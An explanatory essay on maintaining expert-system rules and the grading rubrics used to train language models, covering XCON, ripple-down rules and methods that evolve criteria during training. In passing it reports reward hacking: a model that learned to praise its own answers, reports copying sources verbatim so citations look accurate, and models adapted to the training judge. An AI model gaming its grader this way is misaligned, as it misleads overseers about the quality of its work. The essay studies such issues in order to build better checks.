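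XCON kept growing after Digital took it over. It had 2,500 rules when Polit, a Digital employee, described it in *R1 And Beyond*. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported 6,200 rules in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, with about half changing every year, or roughly 60 a week. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly difficult to change.

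Much of this work was unavoidable because Digital's products kept changing. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. Engineers there couldn't choose when to update their configurator either, because it was of little use for a new product until it could produce valid orders for that product.

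Interactions between rules added to the work of maintaining XCON. Its programming language, OPS, compared every rule with the state of the order at each step. If two rules applied and one used all the other's facts plus some more, OPS chose the more specific rule. Applying that rule changed the state of the order, and the new state determined which rules applied next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

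Suppose an engineer adds a rule for a new multiplexer that runs hot and needs an empty slot beside it. OPS applies the rule as intended because it is more specific than the general rule for multiplexers. But the box now has one fewer free slot, so a disk controller that comes later no longer fits, and a rule a colleague wrote years ago adds a second box to the order. Neither rule is wrong by itself, and the engineer may not know the colleague's rule exists.

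Feigenbaum valued rules because an engineer could add or remove them one at a time. Gaines and Compton point out in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the rules' effects are still interdependent, so a small change can have large effects elsewhere.

The people who made the changes needed training too. Digital's first maintenance group consisted mostly of engineers without AI expertise, none of whom knew XCON's programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

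Digital eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier. Wright and colleagues, citing a 1988 work by Bachant, report that the XCON team divided its rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range. In a chapter on RIME published that year and cited in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, Bachant describes the language as preliminary work toward a knowledge-acquisition tool, so the team seems to have hoped that RIME would also help with collecting rules.

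Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the rewrite was still under way, so they couldn't measure how much time it eventually saved. Modules presumably make the relevant rules easier to find, but they can't remove every interaction, because some exist in the computer being configured. For example, a multiplexer that takes up two slots leaves less room for the disk controller, however an engineer organizes the rules.

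### Ripple-down rules

Compton's group in Sydney had a similar problem with Garvan ES-1, a program that had interpreted thyroid tests since 1984. Its roughly 650 rules for 60 diagnoses had become difficult to maintain. Compton's solution was ripple-down rules, in which experts correct a rule by attaching an exception to it and normally don't edit or delete rules.

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains the method with animals:

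1. An expert sees a frog and adds the rule "IF it croaks, THEN it is a frog." The system stores this frog with the rule as its cornerstone case, the example that justifies it.
2. Another animal croaks, but it has short back legs and black spots. The system concludes that it is a frog. The expert says it is a toad.
3. The expert compares the new animal with the stored frog and chooses a feature that distinguishes them, such as the short back legs.
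4. The system attaches an exception to the frog rule, "IF it has short back legs, THEN it is a toad", and stores the toad as the exception's own cornerstone case.

The system checks the exception only for animals that croak, so a leopard never reaches it. The stored frog isn't recorded as having short back legs, so it is still classified as a frog. Gaines and Compton explain that, in this basic version, a new rule can change the conclusion only for cases that previously fell under one rule, so the expert can ignore all other cases.

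Compton and Jansen also give a real example from the thyroid program. The program gave a patient diagnosis 11 because she had a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, but the correct diagnosis was 15. She differed in three relevant ways from the patient stored with the rule, and the expert used only one of them for the exception, that she was sick. An exception that required all three would have applied to fewer future patients. The choice calls for medical judgment, but the expert only has to justify treating two patients differently, which Compton and Jansen thought experts could do.

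Compton's group rebuilt Garvan ES-1 with about 550 ripple-down rules. Gaines and Compton report that the number of rules the group could develop rose from about two a day to ten an hour. The old rules and years of patient records probably made the rebuilding easier, so the method may not account for the whole increase.

Records from commercial use are more impressive. Richards reports that 14 pathology laboratories had built about 100 rule bases with a product called Labwizard and processed around 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about one minute on average, even when the rule base already contained thousands. According to UNSW, pathologists at one laboratory built more than 16,000 rules as a minor extension of their normal duties. At one minute each, 16,000 rules would take about 270 hours.

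These figures come from Compton and his colleagues, who developed the method. The comparison with PUFF, whose specialist spent just under an hour per rule, is also rough, because each of the method's rules may cover very little. Even so, working pathologists could themselves maintain a rule base more than twice the size of XCON's, which is strong evidence that the work of maintenance depends heavily on how the rules fit together.

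How hard it is to keep rules up to date also depends on the task. Commenting on pathology reports is a classification task, and the comment on one patient does not affect the comment on the next. XCON configured computers, so each component it placed limited the later placements. UNSW describes the method as commercially proven for classification, but lists configuration only among the research demonstrations.

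Ripple-down rules also have a weakness when a profession changes its mind, because the stored cases preserve old conclusions that may need to change. An expert can cancel an old rule by attaching an exception with no conditions, and then add a replacement. But if the outdated advice appears in many branches, someone has to find each one.

### Correcting a rubric

Ripple-down rules are the closest precedent for rubrics written for individual prompts, because in both methods an expert can correct one case without reconsidering the rest. If a specialist adds a criterion about hearing to Fred Braun's rubric, the scores for other prompts don't change.

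Rubric authors could also borrow the cornerstone case by storing a few graded answers with each rubric and rescoring them after every edit. Before the edit, answer E, which falsely claims that gentamicin can't damage hearing, scores 1.00, and answer A scores 0.79. Suppose the new criterion gives this claim a weight of −4. The absolute weights then add up to 18, so E falls to 14/18 = 0.78 and A, which doesn't make the claim, rises to 15/18 = 0.83. The expert can see immediately that the edit has put the two answers in the right order.

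Updating knowledge that many rubrics share is harder. If the recommended use of gentamicin changed, a MYCIN engineer could look for the few rules that mention the drug. But if even 1 percent of HealthBench's criteria depended on the old advice, someone would have to revise about 490 of them. A text search would find the criteria that mention gentamicin but miss any that require a particular dose without naming the drug.

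The larger difference is that a ripple-down exception takes effect with the next patient, whereas a corrected criterion can change the model only through further training, and may not change it even then. If all 16 answers to a prompt follow the old advice, the correction has no effect. The developer would first have to get the model to give the new advice sometimes, perhaps by training it to imitate a few corrected answers.

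Correcting one rubric leaves the others unchanged, but further training on it can change the model's answers to other questions, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. The correction could therefore spread to patients whom no rubric describes, but also to patients who should still get the old treatment. Compton's system guarantees that a new exception leaves unrelated cases alone, whereas a developer who retrains a model can only test it again for unwanted changes.

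### Why a good rubric goes out of date

A rubric can become outdated when professional standards change. In 2017, for example, two major American heart associations lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. An older criterion that called 135/85 normal would have been wrong by their new standard.

When a model writes the rubric, searching current sources can help keep it up to date. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared criteria that a model wrote from memory with criteria based on a web search. After 500 training steps, models averaged 55.6 points across four tests with the criteria from memory and 56.7 with the searched ones, up from 54.7 before this training. The small advantage may not come from newer information, because the searched criteria were also more specific. About 56 percent of them stated a definite fact, compared with 22 percent of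 the others.

**Developers replace the judge.** A company may retire a model that many developers use for grading, or a cheaper one may appear. Surge tests the wording of its rubrics on a particular judge, and the next judge may apply the same wording differently, for example when checking for alliteration. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues replaced both the judge and the model that wrote the criteria with a much weaker model. The average gain from 1,000 training steps fell from 5.7 to 4.4 points. Because the weaker model also wrote new rubrics, the experiment doesn't show how well old criteria work with a new judge.

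A developer can check a replacement judge against stored human verdicts. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* collected such verdicts on several answers to each of 1,000 prompts, half of them from expert fields, and used them to choose a judge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the candidate judges averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. So expert rubrics, which cost the most to write, may also need the most checking when the judge changes.

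**Models pass every criterion.** A criterion that every answer meets no longer affects training, and Shao and colleagues remove many such criteria automatically. But the criterion may still be correct. A model that always recommends a suitable antibiotic for Fred Braun could stop doing so after training on something else, and without the criterion the reward wouldn't reflect the change. Compton's system keeps its old cases for this reason.

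**Models learn to exploit the rubric.** A criterion can also stop working because the model learns during training to meet it without giving a better answer, as when the model in Meta's experiments started praising its own answers. The expert then has to rule out a kind of answer that nobody would have thought of writing before, even though the profession's standards haven't changed.

**Models overtake the authors.** Digital's experts came close to being overtaken when they tested XCON in 1979. Six of them checked its work on 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, but ten involved finer detail than the people who normally configured the systems worked at, so checking the program had become more demanding than doing the job by hand.

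A rubric could hold back a model that is capable of better answers than the rubric's author. If a model proposed a safer treatment for the patient with acidic blood, it would still miss the points for a criterion that requires about 150 mEq of bicarbonate. An expert might recognize the better treatment, but only if someone showed them the answer.

Developers could budget for all this more easily if they had a figure like XCON's 50 percent a year, but the research on revising rubrics during training doesn't provide one. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* only adds criteria to the human-written ones, so its results don't show how many of the originals needed correcting. Shao and colleagues constantly replace criteria, but mostly to keep the rubrics useful for training rather than to correct errors.

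### New criteria from pairs of answers

Both projects automate part of the correction process by having a language model read new answers and write new criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Scale AI's researchers start with a human-written rubric and repeat these steps throughout training:

1. The current model answers a prompt eight times. A comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step, also answers eight times.
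2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, one from each model, along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. Another request merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

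The published algorithm starts each step with an empty list of new criteria, so each criterion applies only to that step's answers. These criteria include avoiding sudden changes of language and long, overly specific lists.

The researchers give a mathematical motivation. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Let g_U be the direction in which training would move the model if the reward measured true quality, and g_R the direction in which the rubric moves it. Then

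$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The last term is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the correct weight reduces the last term, which lowers the limit on how far training can go in the wrong direction. But the formula assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't include the error that a false or irrelevant new criterion adds.

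The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics and, separately, on 1,500 general prompts. The first two columns below show results from the expert training and the last two from the general training. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a standard one.

| Criteria used in training | Held-out expert rubrics | GPQA | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
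|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Written by a model | 37.1 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Written by people | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human, plus one fixed list for all prompts | 39.7 | 36.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Human, plus new criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human, plus new criteria from pairs | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The last row uses the model from the previous step for comparison. New criteria from pairs gave the best result in every column but one, where the version that compared answers with the original model's scored higher, at 31.5. AlpacaEval scores rose by 8.6 points over human rubrics alone, but only by 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the increase. On the held-out expert rubrics, the gain was 2.3 points.

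The table also shows that original rubrics written by people beat those written by o3-mini on seven of the study's nine measures. Gunjal and colleagues had found almost no difference in medicine, but their best generated criteria were based on reference answers, while o3-mini was given only the prompt. Without reference answers, human criteria had a modest advantage in both studies.

### Criteria that evolve with the model

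DR Tulu writes long reports with citations after searching the web and scientific papers. Shao and colleagues wanted criteria that could reflect what the model found during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a few criteria for each question from the results of a web search, and these are kept throughout training. At each training step, it also reads several of the model's reports, along with the searches behind them, and proposes one to five new criteria. These reward useful information that only some reports contain, or penalize faults such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

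To keep the list short, the system ranks the added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the judge scores four reports on three criteria:

- Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0, so the system deletes the criterion.
- Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.43.
- Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.50, so this criterion ranks highest.

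If there are too many criteria, the system keeps the highest-ranked ones. This is sensible for training, but the ranking doesn't account for importance. If none of the current reports contains a rare and dangerous mistake, the rule against it has a standard deviation of 0, so the system deletes the rule along with the trivial criteria.

In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey of research on a computing technique. The initial rubric's only criterion was to mention the paper that introduced the technique. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey. GPT-4.1 detected this and added criteria against irrelevant code, and such code then became less common. A person writing the rubric in advance would be unlikely to include such a criterion.

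In a larger experiment, evolving criteria added up to 2 points to the average across three tests, compared with the initial search-based criteria alone, and the gap widened as training went on. That gain is useful but small next to that of the full reinforcement learning run, which raised DR Tulu's average across four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. Shao and colleagues also found that the models with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on the tests, possibly because they had adapted to what the training judge tended to score highly.

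### What is left for the expert

A model can find differences between answers more cheaply than an expert can, but it is less clear whether it can identify which differences matter or which claims are true. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* illustrates its method with a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The original criterion rewards an answer for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers present as something the rubric should have rewarded. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a false statement.

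Another of the paper's examples is a request for a chemical synthesis. One of the two lists of new criteria printed beneath it is about protecting nerve cells, which is unrelated to the request. This may be only a mistake in preparing the figure, but a chemist who glanced at the list would have noticed the mismatch.

Checking every revision would take experts too long. Writing eight new criteria for each of 1,864 expert prompts, in each of three passes through the data, produces about 45,000 criteria. Checking them would take around 750 hours even at the pathologists' rate of one minute per rule, and many apply to answers that the model will soon stop giving. Experts could instead review a sample, or the criteria that change the ranking of answers most. The researchers also grouped the new criteria into themes, such as practicality and resistance to gaming. An expert could review the themes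 in an afternoon and reject the ones that don't suit the profession.

Comparing answers also can't reveal a change that none of them reflects, such as a new blood pressure threshold. A web search might find the new guideline but also return many older pages that contradict it. Someone who follows the field would know which to trust and could tell the developer which rubrics to revise before the next round of training.

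Shao and colleagues still relied on experts for testing, working with medical specialists to write 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants and the evidence for possible treatments. DR Tulu supported its claims well but recovered fewer of the facts in the experts' answers than systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini. A test by the model that wrote DR Tulu's training criteria might not have revealed this gap. But expert-written tests go out of date for the same reasons as training rubrics. If a guideline changes and nobody updates the test, a model that has learned the new standard will lose points for following it.
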